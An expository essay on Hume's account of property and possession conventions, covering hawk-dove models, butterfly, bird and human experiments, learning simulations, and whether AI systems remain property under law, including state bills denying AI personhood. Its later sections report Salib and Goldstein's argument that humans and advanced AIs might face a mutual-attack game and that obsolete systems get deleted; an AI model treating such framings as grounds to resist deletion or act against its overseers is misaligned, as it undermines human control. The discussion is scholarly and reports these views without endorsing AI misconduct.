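- Succession gives a dead person's goods to the children or near relations. Hume cited the parent's presumed wishes, the encouragement this gives people to work and save, and the ease with which we think of the child after the parent.

#### What accession does

Hume's examples of accession are the fruit of our gardens, the offspring of our cattle and "the work of our slaves". People regard these as the owner's property even before the owner has taken possession of them. A calf born overnight in a distant field belongs to the farmer, so a passer-by who finds it first gains no claim to it. Without such a rule, everything that property yields would start out unowned and open to contest.

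A slave, unlike a tree, can claim what he produces. He does the work and often has the product in his hands, so he would have the better claim if first possession decided the matter. Accession gives the product to the owner because he already owns the slave, so his claim to the work is only as good as his claim to the person. Hume includes the example in a list of what people in fact treated as property, and doesn't defend it. The owner of an AI system can make the same kind of claim to what it produces.

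Hume explained accession by the way the mind moves from one object to another connected with it. The connection works only in one direction. The owner of Great Britain would seem to own the Orkneys too, but nobody would think that the owner of the Orkneys also owned Great Britain. Speed also matters, since soil that a river deposits gradually on a bank belongs to the owner of the bank, but a large piece of land torn from one side and thrown against the other does not until its trees have taken root there.

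Ownership is harder to assign when the new thing matters more than what it came from. Roman lawyers argued for centuries over who owns a cup made from someone else's metal, or a ship made from someone else's wood. One school favored the owner of the material and the other favored the maker. A later compromise gave the cup to the owner of the metal, because it could be melted down again, and the ship to its builder, because it could not be turned back into timber. Hume found this ingenious but thought it rested only on imagination. He concluded that the law has to settle cases like these, which human nature leaves undecided.

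The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke had argued that people own their labour and acquire unowned things by mixing it with them. Hume objected that we can take possession of a meadow merely by grazing cattle on it, and that working on an object only alters it and does not literally join our labour to it. He added that Locke's argument relies on accession anyway, since it extends ownership from something a person already owns to whatever becomes attached to it.

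*To Bestow Stability Upon Possession*, a chapter comparing Hume and Locke, finds that Hume's theory is still a moral account, but is less morally demanding and depends less on historical information than Lockean theories. Lindsay (2021), in *A Defense of Humean Property Theory*, also emphasises that Humean property rights do not rest on moral entitlements that existed before the institution of property. Hume's rules are therefore easier to apply, but they can also protect holdings with a very bad history.

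### One possessor and many rivals

Hume used psychology to explain why the first possessor stands out. People may also settle on possession partly because a thing usually has only one possessor, while many people may want it. This difference in numbers affects which convention lasts when a contest involves more than two players.

In one model of such contests, each player has a label, such as "possessor" or "rival", that doesn't affect the payoffs. Several players in the same contest can share a label. Players sometimes reconsider and adopt whatever strategy does best against the others, apart from occasional mistakes. Enough mistakes in a row can move the population from one convention to another, so in the long run it spends most of its time at the convention that is hardest to leave. When fighting does a lot of harm relative to the value of the prize, players with the less common label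 fight and the others yield. When fighting does little harm, the opposite convention develops.

A contest between one possessor and two rivals suggests why people settle on possession. If the possessor stands firm and the rivals yield, the dispute ends. If the possessor yields instead, the two rivals still have to compete, and because they share the same label, it can't decide between them. With V = 4 and C = 6, they are back in the original game, where each averages only 0.67. So a convention that favours rivals lets only some of them profitably play Hawk, and fewer mistakes can undo it.

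The model also covers two separate populations, like the residents and visitors whose roles never change. If one group is much smaller than the other, its small size alone can give it an advantage, even in two-player contests, provided C is more than twice V. With V = 4 and C = 40, members of the larger group do better to yield once more than a tenth of the smaller group fights, and in a small group a handful of people can make up that tenth.

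### How a convention becomes an obligation

In the argument so far, nobody respects possession because it is right. Yet a villager who came back to find his driftwood gone would be angry, and his neighbours would probably take his side. Hume explained this moral response separately from how people came to follow the rules of property, which he put down to self-interest. He thought people approved of following the rules because of sympathy, which makes us uneasy on behalf of someone who suffers an injustice even when it doesn't affect us.

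Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, restates his own version. A pattern of behaviour comes to seem morally obligatory if three things are true and people generally have reason to believe them:

1. Everyone follows it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Each person who follows it prefers that all the others follow it too, rather than that exactly one of them does not.

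Sugden took the last condition from the American philosopher David Lewis. In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, the condition is that anyone who follows the rule has an interest in his opponents, the people he deals with, following it too. Sugden also allows for a few exceptions there, requiring only that almost everyone follow the rule. The resulting moral belief is his principle of cooperation, which holds that each person ought to follow such a rule as long as everyone else does.

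The conditions describe when a breach of the rule will cause resentment, and they can hold even if keeping the rule is sometimes against a person's interest. Suppose I have good reason to expect you to leave my pile of wood alone, and you deliberately take it. Sugden holds that people naturally resent being harmed when they reasonably expected not to be. Bystanders who follow the same rule sympathise with me. On his account, people's sense that you have done wrong consists of these feelings.

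Resentment can also protect the convention. With V = 4 and C = 3, an intruder who attacks a possessor gains 0.5 on average. If he also loses 1 in goodwill, he ends up losing 0.5 on average, and the rule holds whenever C is above 2. Respect for possession would then reinforce itself, because following the rule leads people to expect it to be followed and to resent breaches that fear of a fight would not prevent.

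Hume described other sources of support for the rules of possession, including parents who teach their children to be honest and the damage that dishonesty does to a reputation. But he didn't think moral feeling was enough in a large society, where the harm a single theft does to the general practice seems remote. People there give in to temptation, so a government has to enforce the rules.

### People whom the convention never benefits

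Hume claimed that every individual is better off with the rules of property than without them. Sugden's condition is less demanding. A person may wish that a rule had never existed but still want others to follow it, given that it exists.

Someone who is the possessor in only one contest out of ten averages 0.4 under the bourgeois rule, but would average 0.67 in the old mixture of Hawks and Doves. He would be better off without the rule, as would anyone who is the possessor in fewer than one contest in six. But if an intruder attacks him when he is the possessor, he gets −1 instead of 4, so he has good reason to want others to respect possession and to resent those who don't. Sugden's principle can therefore bind him even though Hume's claim is false in his case.

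Taken literally, Sugden's condition is too strong even for people who take turns as possessor. A bourgeois player averages 2 against another bourgeois player but 3 against a Dove, so he would be glad for some opponents to give up their goods without a fight. Nobody resents this kind of breach, and Sugden's account of resentment concerns harmful actions, so it seems reasonable to count only harmful breaches.

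Visitors who never possess anything are in a different position even on this reading. A resident can break the rule only by giving way, which gets the visitor 2 instead of 0, so visitors have no cause to resent it. The principle of cooperation therefore doesn't bind them. They yield because fighting would leave them worse off. Residents may well see it differently. A visitor who fights leaves a resident with −1 instead of 4, and other residents will sympathise with the victim. Residents could therefore come to regard yielding as a visitor's duty, even though visitors feel no such duty themselves.

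#### The Vulnerability Objection

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, whose book *Strategic Justice* (2018) Sugden was answering, raises a related problem for theories that base justice on mutual advantage. Some people, such as infants and people with severe disabilities from birth, cannot contribute to the benefits of cooperation. Vanderschraaf argues that a theory that denies them the advantages of justice is not a proper account of justice, and he thinks Hume's theory fails this test. Hume imagined a species of rational creatures too weak to ever make us feel the effects of their resentment. He wrote that we should treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property.

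Sugden replies that Hume was trying to explain why people have the moral feelings they do, and that justice was only Hume's name for one set of rules people feel obliged to follow. Obligations of humanity can be just as strict. A father's duty to look after his children does not depend on what they can do for him, and in Hume's Britain the law required every parish to support its destitute.

Sugden also shows how a practice that begins in mutual advantage could come to include people who can't contribute. In his Mutual Aid Game, one randomly chosen worker falls sick in each period and the others may pay into a collection for him. They support only workers in good standing, and a worker who fails to pay when he should loses that standing until he pays again. If the game is likely enough to continue, paying is in each worker's interest. It is still in the other workers' interest if the group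 treats members who can never pay as always in good standing, as long as there aren't too many of them.

Vanderschraaf takes this to show that obligations to the vulnerable can be part of a system of mutual advantage. Sugden disagrees, because those who can't pay give the others nothing. He suggests that the group might include them out of humanity, or because "everyone who is not sick should pay" shifts easily into "everyone who is not sick should pay if they can". Once people follow the wider rule, they will feel obliged to keep it. He doubts it matters whether we call it a rule of justice.

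This shows that a group could include people who can't contribute, but not that it will. It is also less helpful to visitors, who do contribute. Each time they yield, they spare a resident a fight and get nothing in return. Vanderschraaf's standard might even count them as gaining, because he compares a convention with a free-for-all in which nobody shows restraint. In the hawk–dove game, this is roughly everyone playing Hawk and averaging −1, which is worse than the 0 a visitor gets by yielding.

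Unlike visitors, who can injure a resident who fights them, Hume's imagined creatures can't injure anyone, so a person could take anything valuable they held without risk. Without the threat that makes an intruder yield to a possessor, any restraint people showed would have to come from humane feeling.

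## What tests on animals, people and artificial agents show

If intruders yield only because possessors will fight, two possessors should fight seriously when they meet. The zoologist Nick Davies set up a few such contests among butterflies in 1976. His study became the main field evidence that animals can use possession as an arbitrary rule for settling contests, much like tossing a coin. Later studies of the same species have mostly found evidence against this.

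### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, interviewed Davies about his study of speckled wood butterflies, which took about five weeks in Wytham Woods near Oxford. Some males perch in patches of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females, while others patrol the treetops. When a second male flies into an occupied patch, the two spiral around each other for a few seconds and then one leaves. In the contests Davies watched, the male that already held the patch always returned to it.

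Davies first checked whether the visitors wanted the patches. Each time he netted a holder, another male came down from the treetops, settled in the empty patch and began to defend it. He then released the original holder. The newcomer won every time, even when it had held the patch for only a minute or two and the original holder had held it for hours. Davies had expected the opposite. In case the net had weakened the males, he also released some holders onto empty patches, and they quickly settled there again. This shows that they still wanted a patch, but not that they could fight for one as well as before.

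Davies managed to slip a second male into an occupied patch without the holder noticing in only five cases. Each male then behaved as if the patch were his, and when the two met, they fought far more seriously than in the usual brief spiral. Davies compares them to two people going for the same parking space at the same time. He forgot to record which male kept the patch because he was so thrilled by the fights.

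The convention account predicts such fights when both contestants take themselves to be the possessor. But there were only five, and they also fit any account in which holding a patch makes a male more willing to fight for it, whether because he values it more or because he has warmed up in the sun.

### What later studies of the butterflies found

In the late 1990s, other biologists proposed body temperature as an alternative explanation. A male sitting in a sunlit patch warms up, and a warm butterfly may fly better, so a male that has just spent time in a net could lose because it is cold. Davies had not considered this because the males in the treetops were in warm sunshine too. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested both explanations in experiments on two populations of speckled woods and rejected both. They concluded that the holder usually wins because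 more aggressive males gradually accumulate as holders of patches, and because each win makes a male more likely to win again.

That explains why holders usually win, but it does not easily explain why Davies's newcomers did. They had moved into an empty patch without beating anyone, then defeated its previous holders. Either the capture had affected the original holders after all, or contests worked differently in Wytham that summer than elsewhere.

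Some field observations did not involve netting the butterflies. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe cases in which a holder left his patch of his own accord and another male moved in. The original holder typically won the patch back after a contest in the air. If the butterflies had been following a rule of yielding to whoever was there, he should have left. Even if he still had a claim, like a student who leaves her jacket on a library seat, the other male evidently did not recognise it, because the two had to fight.

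Davies has also given up the idea that an arbitrary rule settled these contests. He told Sridhar that he had adopted it too quickly, and he now thinks the contests were short because patches were plentiful. Vacancies came up so often that most males from the treetops eventually got a patch, so an intruder had little reason to fight for one. This explanation resembles the model by Kokko and colleagues, in which frequent vacancies make waiting more attractive.

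However, an abundance of patches explains only why the contests were short, not which male left. If another patch was easy to find, the holder had as little reason to fight as the intruder. Davies suspects that a real difference in ability usually determined who left, perhaps just that some males found patches faster than others. He has no measurements of this from 1976, so the males in that wood may have followed an arbitrary rule that summer, although the later studies make this less likely.

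The value of a patch also seems to affect how hard males fight. In seven and a half hours of watching from an ash tree, Davies counted more females passing through the sunlit patches than through the treetops, though the statistical evidence was weak. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put females in a large enclosure with two males, one of which held the only sunlit patch. The patch holders got about twice as many matings as the other males. In another enclosure experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, males that had recently met females near a patch persisted longer in contests over it.

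Wickman and Wiklund filmed contests between males for *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (1983). The contests averaged 50 seconds on the first day and 85 on the second, and became shorter after that. Davies's contests had lasted a few seconds, and he thinks contests become longer when patches are scarcer. This fits the hawk–dove game, in which intruders stop yielding once the prize is worth enough compared with the harm from a fight. But it would fit equally well if the butterflies had no rule about possession and fought harder for better prizes.

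In 1976 Davies marked several hundred butterflies with coloured felt-tip pens but never checked whether the colours affected the contests. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that small artificial marks can influence which speckled wood wins. According to *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, males with a red dot were more likely to win than males with a green one, possibly because opponents found them less attractive and chased them more briefly. Such an effect is unlikely to explain Davies's result, in which the newcomer always beat the former holder, unless the marks happened to differ consistently between the two groups.

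### Great tits and the length of possession

Davies had originally wanted to test whether a newcomer becomes harder to remove as it gets to know a territory. Krebs tested this in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*. He removed pairs of great tits, which are small woodland birds, from their territories, waited for other pairs to move in, and released the original pairs. Contests between the returning birds and their replacements lasted longer than contests with neighbours or ordinary intruders, and were more likely to involve physical fighting. The fights were more intense the longer the replacements had been there, up to a peak, and then became less intense.

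The replacements were also more likely to win the longer they had held the territory. A simple convention does not predict this, because if only current possession matters, an hour of it should count as much as a day. A gradual effect makes more sense if birds come to value a territory more as they learn where to find things in it, or if both sides slowly become less certain about whose it is.

The butterflies in Davies's experiment switched roles within minutes. He suggests that they differ from great tits because a patch of sunlight travels 20 or 30 metres across the forest floor in a day, which gives a butterfly little opportunity to learn its characteristics. Time spent on a territory may therefore be a more useful guide for great tits than for speckled woods. In Krebs's birds, then, possession probably does not have the neutral role it has in the simplest hawk–dove model. A small advantage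 for possessors is compatible with the convention account, but it makes it hard to tell how much the convention contributes to their success.

### Counting who wins

Evidence from other species appears at first to strongly support respect for possession. Kokko and colleagues compiled a table of studies that measured how both possession and fighting ability affect animal contests. Fabbri and colleagues describe it as a survey of 100 papers and count 84 species in it that follow the bourgeois rule and one that follows the anti-bourgeois rule.

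However, the table is not evidence for that many bourgeois species. It records whether possessors were more likely to win, and they may win because they are bigger, warmer or better placed in a burrow. The notes to the table mark many such cases. In some species, possessors win only when the two animals are about the same size. About twenty entries, including studies of prawns, cavefish and sand lizards, record no effect of possession. Kokko and colleagues report that most studies comparing possession with fighting ability found that fighting ability had the stronger influence. Leimar and McNamara also think that possessors win mainly because they are better fighters or value the resource more.

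Counting only fights can also make respect for possession look weaker than it is. An intruder that respects possession leaves before a fight starts, so the count will miss it. Kokko and colleagues mention a study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish that left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight. But some of the animals that left may only have been passing through.

Testing the bourgeois rule requires measuring how often intruders who want a resource challenge its possessor, not just how often possessors win. Kokko and colleagues apply this distinction to the speckled wood butterflies that Kemp and Wiklund studied. Possessors tended to win, but the males always started a contest immediately, so they showed no respect for possession.

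The anti-bourgeois rule, under which intruders attack and possessors retreat, seems to be rare. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species that regularly follow it: the often-cited social spider *Oecobius civitas* and the goldeye, a fish that researchers observed in captivity. The spider is a doubtful case, since Kokko and colleagues also cite a later article that takes a different view of it. Possessors' greater strength could explain much of this rarity, because it can make the rule unstable. The animal evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that possessors usually keep what they have than for the claim that they do so because of a convention.

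### People in the laboratory

With people, an experimenter can make possession neutral by design. Fabbri and colleagues did this with 474 participants, mostly students at a university in Rome, who played 30 rounds of the hawk–dove game for money in groups of six. The computer randomly paired the members of each group in every round, so nobody could build a relationship with a particular opponent. The instructions called the two choices "A" and "B" and never mentioned property or possession.

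Each pair competed for 50 tokens, worth one euro. Fabbri and colleagues used these payoffs:

| Payoff to the player who chooses | when the other chooses Hawk | when the other chooses Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −25 | 50 |
| Dove | 0 | 15 |

Two Doves get 15 tokens each instead of 25 because the game deducts a small amount for sharing. If players ignored all differences between them, they would settle on playing Hawk 7 times in 12 (about 58%). Each would then average 6.25 tokens per round (the paper gives 7.5, which doesn't match its payoffs). If one player always yielded to the other, the two would average 25 tokens each.

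Before each game, the experimenters introduced a difference between the two players. They did this in five ways, with separate groups for each:

- **Gift:** the computer gave the 50 tokens to one player at random.
- **Labor:** both players spent a minute moving sliders on a screen to set positions, and whoever completed more of them got the tokens.
- **Treasure Trove:** both searched 25 squares for a hidden code, and the first to find and enter it got the tokens.
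- **Lucky Red:** the computer labelled one player red and the other blue at random, and nobody held the tokens before the game.
- **Master Red:** the players did the same search as in Treasure Trove, but the winner got a colour instead of the tokens.

None of this affected the payoffs. A player who held the tokens had no advantage in a fight and stood to gain no more than the other player.

The table below shows roughly how often people played Hawk. The percentages are converted from the statistical estimates that Fabbri and colleagues report, and apply to a typical participant. The "favoured" player is the one who held the tokens or won the search. In Lucky Red, neither colour had an obvious claim, so the researchers counted a colour as favoured if it had won uncontested more often in that group's first ten rounds.

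| Version | Groups | Favoured player fights | Other player fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 15 | 73% | 32% |
| Treasure Trove | 16 | 67% | 42% |
| Master Red | 18 | 61% | 31% |
| Gift | 15 | 57% | 36% |
| Lucky Red | 15 | 54% | 52% |

In all three versions with possession, people tended toward the bourgeois rule and never toward its opposite, which the simple model does not explain. In Lucky Red, by contrast, people fought about as often as they would have without labels, and only one group out of 15 showed a clear pattern. Thirty rounds were evidently not enough for most groups to turn a meaningless colour into a convention, although in theory they could have.

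Fabbri and colleagues conclude that possession coordinates people better than other differences do. Comparing Gift with Lucky Red partly supports this. In both, chance decided who was favoured, but the other player fought much less often when the favoured player held the tokens.

But people coordinated on the bourgeois rule significantly more often in Master Red, where a player earned a colour and nobody possessed anything before the game, than in Gift, where possession was unearned. Players did the same search in Treasure Trove and Master Red, and only what the winner received differed. The estimates for how well people coordinated are almost identical in those two, so also giving the winner the tokens seems to have added little.

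People in Master Red may have respected merit and not possession, or they may have treated the winner as a kind of first possessor. The winner was also the first to find a hidden treasure code, though the reward was only a colour. The second explanation would fit Sugden's view that people extend familiar rules by analogy. The experiment can't separate the two, because every way of earning a colour involved finding something first.

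Even the strongest convention in the experiment was partial. In Labor, nearly a third of the players without the tokens still fought. They were acting against their own interest, because their opponents fought 73% of the time, and at that rate fighting loses about 5 tokens on average while yielding gains about 4. In Gift, possessors fought about 57% of the time, which is close to the rate at which fighting and yielding earn the same, so an intruder gained little or nothing by respecting possession. If people had played for longer, this weak convention might have grown stronger or disappeared.

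#### Habits people bring with them

The players in Fabbri and colleagues' experiment had grown up in a society with property law, so they may have respected possession because they had learned to do so outside the experiment. The researchers acknowledge this, but point to studies in which young children fight to keep what they have and also recognise other people's possession. Such children probably know nothing about the law, though they may well have learned from their parents not to take things.

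Fabbri and colleagues also mention experiments in which one participant can take money from another who cannot respond. Many people still hold back, at least partly, though the hawk–dove game gives them no reason to. So people may leave some things alone even when the holder is as powerless as Hume's imagined creatures. However, the experiments involve fairly small sums and human holders.

### Programs that learn a rule from scratch

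*Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game* (De Beule, 2012) used a computer simulation to test whether a convention could form among simple learning programs that started without one. Before each game, one program received the signal "First" and the other "Second". The signals had no built-in meaning, and the programs started with no preference for either action.

Each program kept a score for every combination of signal and action, and chose each action with a probability proportional to its score for the signal received. After each game, it reduced both scores for that signal by a fixed percentage, then added its payoff to the score of the action it had taken. Suppose a program starts with a score of 10 for both Hawk and Dove, and the reduction is 5%. It receives "First", plays Hawk against a Dove, and earns 2.5. Its score for Hawk after "First" is now 9.5 + 2.5 = 12,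 and its score for Dove is 9.5. The next time it receives "First", it has about a 56% chance of playing Hawk.

As more programs learned to play Hawk after one signal and Dove after the other, this behaviour became more rewarding for the rest. But a fixed population did not always reach a shared rule, because each program became more set in its behaviour with experience, and some settled on different rules before a common one had formed.

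Replacing old programs with new ones solved this problem when the learning settings were favourable. New programs were still flexible and tended to pick up whatever rule was becoming common, which strengthened that rule. Agreement was never quite complete because some programs were always too new to have learned the rule.

De Beule then let learners compete with programs that always played Hawk or always played Dove. Each population had 100 members, and more successful programs were more likely to survive and multiply. Under a wide range of conditions, learners took over more often than expected from their initial numbers. They needed to play enough games between replacements to learn, and they lost their advantage when they settled on an action too quickly.

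The programs could learn either the bourgeois rule or its mirror image. This supports the theory's claim that payoffs and a visible difference are enough to produce a convention but do not determine which one. The students in Rome, by contrast, consistently favoured the player with the tokens. Whatever made possession stand out for them was missing from the programs, but the simulation did not test possession itself, because "First" was only a label and neither program held the resource before the game.

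De Beule gives the example of a "private property" sign, whose meaning a newcomer has to learn from others. AI agents that run on language models would start from a different position, because the large amounts of human writing their models are trained on already include such signs and many stories about theft. If a group of these agents respected possession, they might have formed the convention among themselves or copied it from people.

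An experiment could help distinguish the two. Agents that had copied the rule should yield to possessors from the first round. Agents that were forming a rule should fight and yield more or less at random at first, and different groups should sometimes end up with opposite rules. Researchers could also replace possession with a meaningless colour, as in Lucky Red, so that the training text offered less guidance about who should yield. If the agents still reached a stable rule, they would have done what 14 of the 15 human groups failed to do in 30 rounds.

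## What keeps AI systems in the position of property

The learning programs in De Beule's simulation competed with each other for a resource. In present-day contests over AI, the AI system is the resource that people, companies and states compete for, so it remains a possession whoever wins.

This practice has two parts that could fail separately. People respect a particular owner's possession of an AI system, and they assume that AI systems are the kind of thing people can own. A bicycle thief ignores the owner's claim but still treats the bicycle as something to ride or sell. Theft of AI systems could likewise become common without anyone starting to doubt that they are property.

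### What the owner of an AI system holds

An AI system consists of several things, and different legal rules apply to each. The weights are ordinary computer files containing the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. The hardware is the chips and other machines that run the model. An AI agent also acts through accounts, such as a login with a cloud company or a bank account that pays its bills. The last component is the output, such as text, code or images.

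The law treats hardware like any other machine, and an account generally belongs to whoever signed the contract for it. Companies protect a model's weights mainly through secrecy, contracts and laws against computer crime. It is unclear whether copyright also covers the weights, since no person chose the individual numbers.

The natural rule for output is Hume's accession, under which a farmer owns a calf before he has found it. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill from 2025, has a rule of this kind, which would attribute all assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. These could be three different people, as when a company trains a model that a hospital deploys and a doctor operates, and the bill doesn't rank their claims. In practice, contracts usually settle the matter. OpenAI's terms of use, for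 example, assign the company's rights in the output to the user.

Copyright law limits ownership of what AI systems produce. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler therefore could not register an image that he credited entirely to his AI system. He could keep the file, but he could not use copyright to stop others from copying the image. In 1988, by contrast, the British Parliament made the person who arranges for a computer to generate a work its legal author. This is much closer to the rule that a farmer who owns a cow also owns her calf.

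### Self-enforcing and self-reinforcing practices

*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) identifies a problem with explaining institutions as self-enforcing. If everyone is already doing the best they can given what others do, the institution should change only when something outside it changes. Yet some institutions gradually strengthen or destroy themselves.

Greif and Laitin look at the conditions that keep a practice going, such as the payoffs and the number of players. We take these conditions as fixed when we ask whether a practice holds today, but over a longer period the practice may change some of them. Greif and Laitin call these slowly changing conditions "quasi-parameters". A self-reinforcing practice changes them so that it holds in more circumstances, while a self-undermining one changes them so that it holds in fewer.

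Respect for possession depends on C staying above V. Suppose V is 4 and the practice leads owners to improve their defences, so that C slowly rises from 6 to 10. People respect possession just as they did before, but the practice could now survive a doubling of V. If C instead slowly falls to 4.5, people still respect possession, but a small rise in V would end the practice. Greif and Laitin stress that an institution can undermine itself for a long time before anyone departs from it. People's respect for ownership of AI systems today is therefore little evidence of how much pressure the practice could withstand.

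### Three ways to break with the practice

#### A rival takes the system

A company that wants another company's AI system has to compare what the system is worth with what it could lose by taking it. It might have to pay damages, face criminal charges or lose its customers' trust. These losses make up its C in the hawk–dove game, and if they are large enough, it does better to leave the system alone.

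Most of this C comes from courts and police, whereas possessors in Sugden's account can do without them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) discuss a similar theory by the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes largely through informal norms. Salib and Goldstein reply that such norms work best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, whereas an economy full of advanced AI would involve complicated dealings between strangers, who need formal law.

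States are closer to the players in the original game because they have no court above them. A government that could steal a foreign company's model holds back mainly because the company's government could harm it in return. If that harm is small compared with the model's value, the convention gives the thief no reason to hold back. Even a successful theft only changes who holds the system.

#### An owner gives up its claim

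If a company announced that it no longer owned one of its models, the model would probably go to whoever took it next, under Hume's rule of occupation. Without legal personhood, the model could not own itself or sign a contract for the computers it needs. The company would lose a valuable asset, and the model would get a new owner or stop running.

Salib and Goldstein think companies are unlikely to give obsolete systems their own bank accounts unless the law requires it. They say a system becomes obsolete to its owner when a replacement shares more of the owner's goals, since a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The owner then has little reason to keep the older system, and deleting it is cheaper than providing for it.

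#### A court or legislature recognises the system

A judge could rule that an AI system has a right to keep its earnings, or that its owner may not delete it. Salib and Goldstein argue that individual judges are unlikely to ignore written law in this way, even if they think recognising AI rights would be wise. Such a judge would also need a higher court to uphold the ruling and police to enforce it.

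A bank would face a similar problem if an AI agent asked to open an account in its own name. Suppose the bank would earn 1 if the courts later accepted the agent as a customer, and would lose 9 if they didn't, because it had paid out money on instructions that had no legal force. The bank should refuse unless it is more than 90% confident that the courts will accept the agent. A company that wants to sign a contract with the agent is likewise unsure whether the bank will recognise it. Each of them could be willing to recognise the agent if the others did, and still be right to refuse because it isn't confident enough that they will.

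In Salib and Goldstein's view, if the law designates highly capable AI systems as property, it will ratify people's treatment of them as property, "at least in the medium run". Police enforce the owner's decisions, judges uphold them, and companies plan accordingly, each knowing from the written law what to expect from the others. This argument is based on how officials and companies usually behave, without evidence from cases in which an AI system sought recognition.

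Salib and Goldstein use coordination mainly to argue for AI rights. They think humans and advanced AIs could face a game in which each side prefers peace if the other is peaceful, and prefers to attack if the other is about to attack. In their view, granting AIs the right to hold property and make contracts would signal that humans intend to cooperate. But the same reasoning helps explain why present law is hard to change. If a law can coordinate people on recognising AI systems' rights, a law that designates those systems as property can coordinate people on denying those rights.

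Salib and Goldstein doubt that the law only records arrangements that people would reach anyway, because a group can remain in a bad arrangement when no member gains by being the only one to leave, as the bank in the example illustrates. So even if recognising AI systems were valuable, banks and companies might not start to do it and lead the law to follow.

A legislature, however, can change everyone's expectations at once. A statute that recognised AI systems would give judges, police and banks a reason to switch together. One statute could therefore end the practice of treating AI systems as property, even if that practice could withstand departures by individuals.

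### State laws against AI personhood

Several US legislatures have recently voted on whether to recognise AI systems, and all those that passed a law made recognition harder. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem and opposes these laws in their present form, counted at least nine states that had introduced or enacted such measures. His June 2026 list of pending bills was already out of date, because Tennessee's bill had become law in April and Missouri's had reportedly failed in May.

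| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Bars government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Law since 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
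| Oklahoma | Denies AI systems personhood and legal rights | Passed the House in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Missouri | Declares AI non-sentient; denies it personhood and, in the Senate versions, ownership of property | Died in May 2026 |
| Ohio | Declares AI non-sentient; denies it personhood and ownership of property | In a House committee since October 2025 |
| Washington and South Carolina | Deny personhood to a list of non-human things that includes AI | Introduced |
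| Kentucky | Would state that AI is not a person | Bill requested for the 2027 session |

Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah as restrictions on government recognition. Tennessee changed a definition that applies throughout its legal code. The vote was 93 to 2 in one chamber and 26 to 6 in the other, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. In Oklahoma, the House approved a bill 94 to 2. A Senate committee also approved it in April, but the full Senate never passed it, according to PolicyRisk's *HB 3546*.

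Ohio's bill has the most detailed provisions on property. It would prevent AI systems from "owning, controlling, or holding title to" any property, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. It would also bar them from marrying or serving as company directors. These rules would apply however capable AI systems became, because the bill's definition of AI expressly covers artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* lists committee testimony from October and November 2025.

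Missouri legislators introduced several similar bills. LegiList's *Creates provisions relating to artificial intelligence* summarises one that would attribute an AI system's assets to people or organisations. A House committee voted 10 to 0 for a version that dropped the definition of "owner" and added one of "deployer", according to a House summary. Ungovr, a tracker of state legislation, reports that the House bills died when the session ended.

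As summarized, these measures deny that AI systems are persons but do not declare them property. In law, something can be neither, like the air. But if an AI system can never be an owner, whatever it produces or controls must belong to someone else or to nobody. Under Ohio's bill, nothing connected with an AI system could be without an owner.

#### What the sponsors wanted

Most of the sponsors worried that people might use AI systems to escape blame. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Representative Cody Maynard compared AI to a hammer and said he wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their self-driving cars. Adrielle Camuel, who requested the Kentucky bill, told LEX 18 that she wanted people who use AI to commit a crime to remain criminally responsible.

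Others were reacting to AI systems in positions that people normally hold. Tennessee's sponsors mentioned companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). When someone asked the Ohio sponsor how he could know that AI would never have inner experience, he answered that humans bear God's image.

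The dispute in Washington State began when voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill to prevent non-human things from acquiring legal status, including AI, weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Rost found the same 11 categories in the Washington, South Carolina and Missouri bills, with definitions copied from Utah's law.

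### Does the practice reinforce itself?

These laws count as self-reinforcement in Greif and Laitin's sense only if the practice of owning AI systems helped produce them. Maynard's bill fits fairly well, because some companies that own AI systems might try to blame the systems for accidents, and legislators respond by confirming that the systems cannot be responsible. The Washington bill fits much less well, because a dispute about rivers would have prompted it even if nobody had owned an AI system.

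The laws make recognition harder wherever they apply. A judge in Utah inclined to treat an AI system as a person would now have to overcome a statute as well as the doubts of other judges. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. If it wins, the courts could have more freedom to recognise AI systems as persons.

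A later legislature could repeal these laws, although Rost says they close the question permanently. They put the burden of acting on anyone who wants AI systems recognized as persons. Rost proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that legislators be required to review them if a major scientific body reports a significant change in what is known about AI minds. Under either proposal, AI systems would remain non-persons for now, but treating them that way would need fresh support from time to time.

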